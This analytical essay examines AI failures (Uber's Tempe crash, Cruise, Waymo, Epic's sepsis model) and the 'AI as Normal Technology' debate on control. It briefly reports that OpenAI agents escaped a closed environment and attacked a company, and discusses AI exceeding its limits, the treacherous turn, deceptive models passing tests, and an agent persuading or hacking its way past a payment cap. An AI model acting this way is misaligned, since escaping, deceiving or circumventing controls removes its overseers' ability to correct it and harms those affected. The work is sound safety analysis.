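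The first risk was bugs, including bad behaviour by a learned system in a situation its designers hadn't foreseen. The second was cyberattack. The third was named after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't stop it. For example, a passenger tells a driverless car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it sets off at 125 mph. The fourth was the handover of control between a person and a machine. Some airline accidents have happened after pilots took over from an autopilot and misunderstood what the aircraft was doing. The last was the effect of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

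Dietterich told Stauth (2015) in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* that the biggest risk was that AI algorithms "may not always work". He said engineers should therefore build systems that stay safe even when their AI components make mistakes.

Dietterich and Horvitz also wanted long-term research to continue, and to lead to new safety practices if researchers found a significant risk.

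Dietterich and Horvitz also wrote that many of the frightening stories about superintelligence are variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Someone who agrees with Bostrom can argue that if the stories are variations on the airport car, then the airport car is a small-scale version of the long-term problem, and they have conceded that the problem is real.

A LessWrong post complained that an earlier version of the article never engaged with the idea that superintelligence makes control qualitatively harder. The post was retitled *(misleading title removed)* after commenters objected that it misrepresented the article. One commenter pointed out that the two men who wrote the article had both signed the 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI.

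The complaint is fair, though. Dietterich and Horvitz's remedy is a system that will "ask for directions" when it needs to and is always open to feedback. That would work for a car, whose passenger can tell it to slow down. But if Bostrom is right about instrumental convergence, a superintelligent agent with the wrong goal would have a reason to avoid feedback, so the remedy depends on cooperation that Bostrom doubts such an agent would give. Carmakers have to solve the smaller problem of making cars that ask for and accept feedback, whether or not he is right.

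### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

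| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software classified her as | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
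| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator took the wheel |

Radar detected the woman about 350 feet away, and even within the software's limits on braking, the car could have stopped in less than half that distance. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her past positions, treated her as a new object, and assumed she was standing still. Once it had classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for a moment, it assumed she was following her lane. A few seconds of continuous tracking would have shown that she was moving steadily across the road.

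The software never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing this, and the company's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

Uber had also limited how the software could brake. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't warn the operator when this delay began. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. It wasn't designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

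Removing the one-second delay might not have helped much by itself. The software had already lost more than four seconds by the time it recognised the emergency. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking from that moment at the permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20. But Uber also limited how abruptly the brakes could come on, and within that limit the impact speed would still have been 30 mph or more.

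The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its ordinary system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's much less ambitious software would therefore probably have saved her life.

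### The operator and the company

Uber was relying on the operator to deal with emergencies. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. She looked down six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her less hard.

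Investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber, because people who supervise a machine that usually works typically become inattentive for long periods, and the company had done little to prevent this. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's.

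The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or manager whose only job was safety. The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced, as contributing factors.

The crash closely fits Dietterich and Horvitz's handover risk, since the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for a person to act on it. The lost tracking history and the failure to account for jaywalkers are bugs in the broad sense, although the software did what its designers had specified and reported no faults. The suppressed braking loosely resembles the Sorcerer's Apprentice, because the system followed a rule meant to prevent needless braking when people would have wanted it to brake. The resemblance is only loose because the engineers had chosen that behaviour themselves.

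Cyberattack and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth played no part. The biggest gap in the list is that none of the five risks covers a company that removes the second operator, switches off the backup brakes and doesn't watch its own recordings. Dietterich's advice to build systems that survive the AI's mistakes comes closer to covering this, and Uber had removed most of the protections that advice calls for.

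None of these failures depended on a superintelligence, or even an especially capable machine. Uber fixed much of the problem with ordinary engineering. It stopped discarding tracking histories, changed its software to account for jaywalkers, left Volvo's automatic braking switched on and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

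A driverless car can also do harm after a collision. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The taxi then tried to pull over, which is normally sensible, and dragged her about 20 feet. As at Uber, the company's own conduct made the software failure worse. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, saying, among other things, that the company had withheld footage of the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

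### Why rare failures are hard to rule out

Fixing the causes of one crash doesn't establish that a car is safe, because the next crash may have different causes. Measuring the car's safety by counting deaths would take a great many miles of driving, because human drivers cause so few. In the United States in 2013, there were about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven.

Suppose a driverless fleet is exactly as dangerous as that, with a death rate of *r* per mile. The probability that it covers *n* miles without a death is about *e*^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the fleet is safer than this, one needs to drive far enough without a death for that probability to fall to 5%:

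*n* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles.

The American research organisation RAND published this calculation in 2016, when the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles. Four days after the Tempe crash, a NASA engineer sent it to a mailing list for safety specialists. According to the passage he quoted in Smith (2018), *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years.

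Those 275 million miles would show only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that confirming a 20% lower death rate would take 5 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 55 deaths over that distance and the better fleet about 44, but chance alone commonly shifts a count of that size by six or seven. The paper criticises RAND and others for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. Better statistics can reduce the number of miles needed, but it would still be more than a developer could drive before putting cars on the road.

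The problem also arises outside AI. Ladkin (2025) complained in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that RAND's researchers failed to mention two aerospace papers published almost 25 years earlier. Learned systems make the problem harder. The calculation assumes that the system being tested stays the same, but companies keep changing their software. It also assumes that the test miles resemble future miles, which distribution shift puts in doubt.

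### Waymo's record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has now driven about as far as RAND's calculation requires. In September 2026 Waymo reported on 270 million miles driven without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June. It estimated that its cars had 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 1,026 crashes for the human drivers and 185 for Waymo. A count of 185 would typically vary by perhaps 14 through chance, so chance can't explain the difference. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

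The comparison is much less informative about deaths alone. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 270 million miles, so one death more or less would change the comparison a great deal.

These are Waymo's own figures, and the company chose the human benchmark. But Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review and that Waymo has to report its crashes to federal authorities. More importantly, Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's online safety hub compares its cars with people driving on surface streets, so the results don't necessarily apply to freeways.

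In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard". According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101. Another had reportedly failed to comply with a police vehicle slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zone. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company then took its driverless cars off freeways in every market.

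Waymo had already tried to fix this before the November incidents. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Something similar may have happened with school buses. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because some had passed buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that federal regulators are now asking whether the new software worked, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the software everywhere. Waymo says it has had no citations for such violations since March 2026.

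A car can therefore be much safer than people on average and still do things that hardly any sober person would do. The Go programs also played superbly on average and had strange lapses, but in their case somebody was looking for the lapses. Waymo's passengers are probably still right to prefer its cars on city streets. But a road crew working behind traffic cones needs to know how the car behaves around road crews, and an average doesn't show that.

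This looks rather like the first half of Bostrom's story about the treacherous turn, where smarter software really is safer. Waymo's progress isn't evidence against his argument, nor is the Tempe crash evidence for it, because neither car could recognise a test and behave well in order to pass it. Someone who rejects his argument has just as much reason to want cars that stop for school buses.

### A warning system outside its developer's tests

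The sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, was a far simpler system. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model estimated each patient's risk from hospital records using a weighted sum, as a linear classifier does. Epic had developed it on records from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it.

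*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. A randomly chosen patient with sepsis got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and chance would give 50%.

Wong and colleagues also looked at what would happen if the system raised an alert at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range. Their results work out roughly as follows for every 1,000 hospital stays (some totals are off by one because of rounding).

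| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 774 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and seven out of eight alerts were false. Most of the correct alerts were of little use, because doctors had already started treatment in time. Only about 5 of the 22 correct alerts were for patients who hadn't received antibiotics promptly, so there were about 38 alerts for each patient an alert might have helped. Doctors who get that many false alarms may start ignoring the alerts, and then the handover from machine to person fails much as it did in Tempe.

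Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it, and that the study tested it without tuning. Even if Epic is right, the objection points to a robustness problem, because a model that works only after local adjustment will fail wherever a hospital skips that step. The study measured predictions rather than injuries, so it doesn't show how many patients the model harmed, if any.

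Distribution shift is one plausible explanation, since Michigan's patients and record-keeping may have differed from those in Epic's data. A 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues suggested another. In the same kind of comparison, the model scored 87% when they counted predictions from the whole stay, 62% when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model seems to have learned partly from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so it could score well in a test that counted late predictions while telling doctors little they didn't already know.

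Epic released a revised version in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data, which addresses the first explanation. The 2024 study used records from before the revision, so its figures don't describe the new version. Hospitals that use the new version still need to test how well it works at the point when a doctor could act on the warning.

This sort of testing would be just as valuable if superintelligence never arrived. In the funding formula, *b* is clearly above zero. Whether it exceeds *c*, the value of the best rival project, depends on factors such as how many hospitals use the model and how much a better alarm would improve treatment, which we can't estimate from any theory of superintelligence.

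### Counting incidents

Several organisations keep lists of such failures. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which collects reports, many of them from the news. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* lists 233 incidents for 2024, based on that database, up from 149 the year before.

More people were using AI and journalists were paying more attention to it, so that rise of 56% doesn't mean that AI became 56% more dangerous. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo's cars tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but the Los Angeles Times found that the number per million miles was falling. The AI Incident Database has no equivalent of miles driven, because nobody knows how many times people used an AI system in 2024 without anything going wrong.

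The entries also differ greatly in size. A single taxi in a flooded street can count as one incident, and so can a sepsis model that misses 1,709 cases in one hospital. The taxi is much more likely to get into the news, because bystanders can film it and Waymo has to report crashes to regulators. A missed sepsis case looks like an ordinary illness that got worse, and it may take a study of tens of thousands of hospital stays to show that software was involved. So the lists probably undercount failures that are hard to notice, by an unknown amount.

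Critics of Bostrom can fairly use these lists to show that AI does harm without being very intelligent, but not to show that the larger danger is absent. Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance of happening every year, and ten years pass without one. By the same reasoning as in RAND's calculation, this rules out, with 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about 26%. A 1% annual chance would be alarming, but ten years without a catastrophe could hardly distinguish it from zero. The calculation also assumes the systems stay the same, whereas Bostrom's argument is about systems much more capable than any on the lists.

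## The proposal to treat AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, is the fullest current alternative to Bostrom's account of AI. Its examples include Uber's self-driving division and Epic's sepsis model. Narayanan and Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the world a great deal, but over decades. They think people can stay in control of it without a technical breakthrough, and they worry most about what people and companies will do with it. They plan to publish a book-length version in 2027, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

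"AI as Normal Technology" argues that superintelligence is incoherent as people usually describe it, and proposes a safety policy that doesn't assume it. The essay therefore gives a good idea of how much of AI safety someone can keep after dropping Bostrom's central assumption. It also makes two predictions that researchers have since begun to test.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" causes confusion, because nobody can rank different species on a single scale of it, let alone machines. They prefer to talk about capability, roughly what a system can do, and power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better tools and more knowledge let them alter the planet's climate. On this view, AI is another such tool, and it isn't more intelligent in any useful sense than people using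 it.

The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and superintelligence soon follows. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the same reasoning would show that no machine can be bigger than a person. It's hard to say whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a human, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Likewise, a machine could be so far ahead of people that the difficulty of defining intelligence wouldn't matter. This seems right, but it doesn't settle much, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely.

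Another problem with comparing AI to people who use AI is that the people may contribute nothing. "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that in chess, a person with a computer can hardly do better than play whatever the computer suggests. The pair is as strong as the computer only because the person follows it. If the same thing happened in running a company, people using AI would formally be in charge, but the AI would be making the decisions.

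The more useful part of the proposal is a causal chain in which greater capability may give AI systems more power, and more power may lead to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure it has good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills but requires a manager's approval for any payment over £500. If the company switches to a far more capable agent and keeps the limit, the new agent has no more authority over the money than the old one. A defender of Bostrom would answer that the new agent might talk the manager into raising the limit, or break into the payment system. So the proposal depends on how well such limits hold against a system that is very good at persuasion or hacking.

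Narayanan and Kapoor list many such controls, most of them from older branches of engineering. Companies can audit a system before using it and monitor it afterwards. They can install circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and follow the principle of least privilege, giving the system access only to what its task requires. They can also make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would either approve actions without checking them or slow the work down so much that a less careful competitor would win. They predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work.

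### Slow adoption

"AI as Normal Technology" argues against expecting sudden upheaval, because a new AI method changes little until it becomes a product and people reorganize their work around it. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories before they gained much from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Learning is also slower where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero could learn a board game in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars have taken more than two decades because their developers couldn't let them crash millions of times.

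The AI Futures Project objects that this argument considers only the most cautious users. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A hospital may take years to adopt a sepsis model, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot immediately, without approval. The fastest adopters may matter most, and they include the AI companies themselves, which can use AI in AI research without that kind of approval.

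Epic's model doesn't fit the essay's argument very well either. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before outside researchers discovered its failure, yet Narayanan and Kapoor cite that failure as a reason cautious institutions take so long to adopt complicated AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably still right about the economy as a whole. They argue that AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use in the world, so faster progress in AI companies' laboratories matters less than it seems. This argument holds for jobs and productivity, but it is much less convincing for a system that could do damage from inside the laboratory.

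### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor explain where defences should go with the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal an employee's password. The criminal collects details from social media, has a model write a friendly email that mentions them, and sends it with a link to a fake login page. Writing a persuasive email is an ordinary request, and the model can't distinguish an email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud. Training it to refuse all such requests would stop it from writing the criminal's email, but honest users would lose a useful tool.

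Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main protection has to come downstream, where an attack does its damage. Spam filters can catch phishing emails, browsers can block fake pages, and companies can train their staff. These defences work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Against biological weapons, the equivalent is screening orders for dangerous materials. Narayanan and Kapoor want to rely on the same defences if an AI system itself has bad goals, since a power grid that can withstand human hackers is also harder for a machine to bring down.

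This argument gives some robustness research a lower priority for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. If a model lacks the context to recognise fraud, making its refusals harder to get round won't stop much fraud. But the argument is weaker for requests that are dangerous whoever makes them, such as step-by-step instructions for producing a nerve agent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse can deter casual attackers, but they don't expect it to stop determined ones.

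### Early failure and deception

Narayanan and Kapoor also have an answer to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. If someone told a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it took the command too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would then switch it off and send it back. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a machine without common sense would fail long before anyone let it run a factory.

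This is a good argument against the crudest version of the story. It assumes that organisations start small and respond to what they see. The AI Futures Project's counterexample is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 after its owners told it to avoid political correctness. The failure happened in a fairly minor use and the company briefly withdrew Grok, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But Grok soon came back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. At around the same time, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, including Grok's maker. A contract doesn't put a chatbot in charge of weapons, but the company doesn't seem to have lost much trust over the failure. The argument also assumes that early failures stay small, but OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July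 2026 after getting out of a closed environment.

A system that hides its goals is a harder case because it would pass the early tests on purpose, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they regard it as a "mere engineering problem", though an important one. In their view, developers can detect deception by examining a model's internal workings and by using other AI systems to check it. A deceptive model that passed these checks would still have to get past downstream defences. In effect, they hope to test for things that a system can't easily fake.

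Engineers may solve the problem of deception, but calling it an engineering problem doesn't tell us when, because some engineering problems take a year to solve and others take fifty. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the advantage of looking inside a model depends on how its developers designed it and how much they invest in understanding it.

### Four groups of resilience measures

Since nobody can foresee every way in which AI might do harm, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience. They sort the measures into four groups:

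| Group | Examples | If AI became a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still helpful |
| Building the capacity for defence and policymaking | Research on risks, technical experts in government, transparency rules for developers | Still helpful |
| Defending against harm from AI | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, help for defenders who adopt AI | Still helpful |
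| Spreading AI and control over it | Open model releases, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Might make it harder to control |

They hope that everyone can support the first three groups, whatever they expect of AI.

The two views conflict over the fourth group of policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor call this tension "inescapable". Someone who fears a superintelligence wants few organisations to have the most powerful AI, so that governments can watch them. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that those organisations would abuse their power, and that one weakness in a model everybody uses would expose everybody at once. They recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect.

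Changing course is possible with regulators or competition law, but much less so with open releases, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Suppose that releasing a certain model brings a benefit of *g* if AI stays normal and a loss of *L* if it leads to an uncontrollable superintelligence, and that *p* is the probability of the latter. Releasing it is the better choice only when

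(1 − *p*)·*g* > *p*·*L*, which means *p* < *g* / (*g* + *L*).

With invented values of 5 for *g* and 95 for *L*, the limit is 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the calculation because they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating *p*. But a government still has to allow the release or forbid it, and allowing it means acting as though *p* were below the limit.

The conflict between reducing the danger of a runaway system and limiting the concentration of power may be narrower than "AI as Normal Technology" suggests. The AI Futures Project says it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving companies unregulated, and that it expects the companies' models to become dangerous long before open ones do. Rules for the largest companies, or treaties between countries, could then reduce both risks.

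### The prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to surpass people by a wide margin at only a few real-world tasks, mostly ones that demand great speed. In many other areas, they think chance limits performance and people are already close to that limit. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

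The limit is easy to see with the Brier score, a common measure of a forecaster's error. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event really has a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster says 70% and can expect a score of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Someone who says 60% can expect a score of 0.22. No machine can score below 0.21 on such questions, and people who are slightly off score only slightly worse.

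However, the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. If an event looks like an even bet to anyone who hasn't read a certain document, the best possible score for those people is 0.25. If reading the document would move an estimate to either 90% or 10%, depending on its contents, the best possible score for its readers is 0.09. A system that reads more than people have time to read can therefore beat a limit that seemed to come from chance.

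The AI Futures Project made a similar objection in 2025. It argued that an observer in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Researchers then identified superforecasters, and later found ways of combining many people's forecasts that beat those of individuals. The Project saw no reason why progress should stop exactly at the current human record, though it admitted that the limit might be close to it.

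Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI models in February 2026 and projected that AI might pass them by the middle of 2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its own regularly updated set of questions. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

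These impressive results don't yet refute the prediction. Parity here means that the Institute found no detectable difference between the two groups, and Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better. If people are near the limit, we would expect AI to catch up with them and then stop improving.

Winning a tournament is only slightly better evidence of superiority. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares recent tournament wins to exhibition results and says they fall short of a strict head-to-head test. When many AI systems enter a contest, one of them can also win by luck. The questions also weren't all geopolitical. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, a Slovenian newspaper report, mentions questions about a hantavirus outbreak and the price of oil.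 Beating individual entrants also doesn't show that AI would beat a trained team.

The way AI systems beat human forecasters is a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay says that limits on human speed are irrelevant in most areas. Those limits seem to matter a good deal in forecasting, because a slow reader has to guess at things that a fast one can look up. The forecaster writes that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, his company's system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's electoral board. The best human forecasters already use AI to gather information, so at least some of the people who lost to AI systems may have been using AI themselves.

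*The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. Policymakers need answers to them more than they need to know who will win the election.

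### The prediction about persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

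The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and it beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

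The AI's advantage over the coached debaters did disappear when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, whereas a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were bad at telling them apart.

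In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, fundraisers from a company that had worked for the charity for years raised the average gift by about 7p, and AI raised it by about 21p.

None of this directly tests the prediction, which concerns persuading people to act against their own self-interest. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey. Donating did cost them money, but at most £1 that they had just received, and many people give to charity without any persuading. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed this kind of evidence. They discussed an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, and said that we could learn little from it about whether AI could get people to do something dangerous. A proper test would have to involve asking people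 for something they have good reason to refuse, such as a password or their savings.

The results do weaken the reason behind the prediction, which was that human persuaders are close to the limit of what is possible. If they were, the best of them should have been hard to beat, but none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average. This applies only to text conversations. Fundraisers usually talk to people face to face, and they might do better there.

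Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision about giving. This is reassuring about elections if campaigns can reach each voter only once or twice, but less so about the manager with the £500 limit, who could approve the payment a minute after an agent persuaded him.

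The example of the manager also shows that the prediction may be too narrow for Narayanan and Kapoor's purpose. They say that control will be much easier if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded worry. But a manager who raises the limit thinks the agent has given him a good reason, not that he is acting against his interests. To gain power in this way, an AI system would mostly need to change people's beliefs, which is what Hackenburg and colleagues measured. On the other hand, their slowed-down AI suggests that a company could limit how much an agent may write to the people who supervise it, which is the type of control the essay recommends.

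### What the two sides agree on

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most deeply with the AI Futures Project about what happens when AI does AI research. In 2025 the Project expected recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems that would make the essay's reassurances irrelevant. It regards Narayanan and Kapoor's controls as suitable for AI of roughly human ability but hopeless against anything much stronger. A good password keeps out ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. The Project compares alignment to the loyalty checks that intelligence agencies run on their own staff because they know this about each other.

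Even so, the Project called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". In November 2025 the two sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

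Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. Without a condition like this, they could have called almost any future normal. But an earlier sign would be better, since by the time strong AGI is in use, it may be too late to change policy. The two sides said they were working on measurements that might distinguish the futures they predict sooner.

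Both sides accept that nobody has solved alignment and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss. Their statement in Asterisk concludes that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also want outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, and monitoring of companies that might secretly automate AI research. None of these proposals requires a belief in superintelligence. The two sides still disagree about whether limits on an AI system's power would be enough once it was much more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in such limits, while AI 2027 predicts that they would fail and therefore treats alignment as essential.

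### Derek Thompson and the reply of May 2026

Some readers agree with the essay about jobs but not about AI's dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan answer one of them, the journalist Derek Thompson, in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026. Economic growth has been about average, American unemployment is below 5%, and employment is rising even in occupations that seemed vulnerable to AI. But Thompson thinks AI is abnormally dangerous because it develops abilities that its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from selling some products.

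Kapoor and Narayanan reply that their views on jobs and on misuse rest on separate arguments. Slow adoption explains why AI hasn't transformed the labour market, but it offers no protection against criminals, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, so evidence of slow adoption can't show that AI is safe.

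Kapoor and Narayanan then argue that defenders can gain the advantage over attackers. For years, programs have been far better than unaided people at finding security flaws in software. Although anyone could download these programs, they became mainly a tool for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be rough, and that fifteen-year-olds brought down major websites in the early days of the internet. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. The comparison assumes that the defenders' tools do what the defenders want. The AI Futures Project points out that giving defenders more AI doesn't help if the AI systems on both sides have bad goals of their own.

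They think restricting AI wouldn't gain much time. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are public, and freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To restrict access to dangerous abilities, a government would have to control what companies and researchers publish, and keep adding controls as the technology spread. They are more sympathetic to milder measures, such as testing models before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. For example, a few months might help a hospital a lot if it used them to fix its software.

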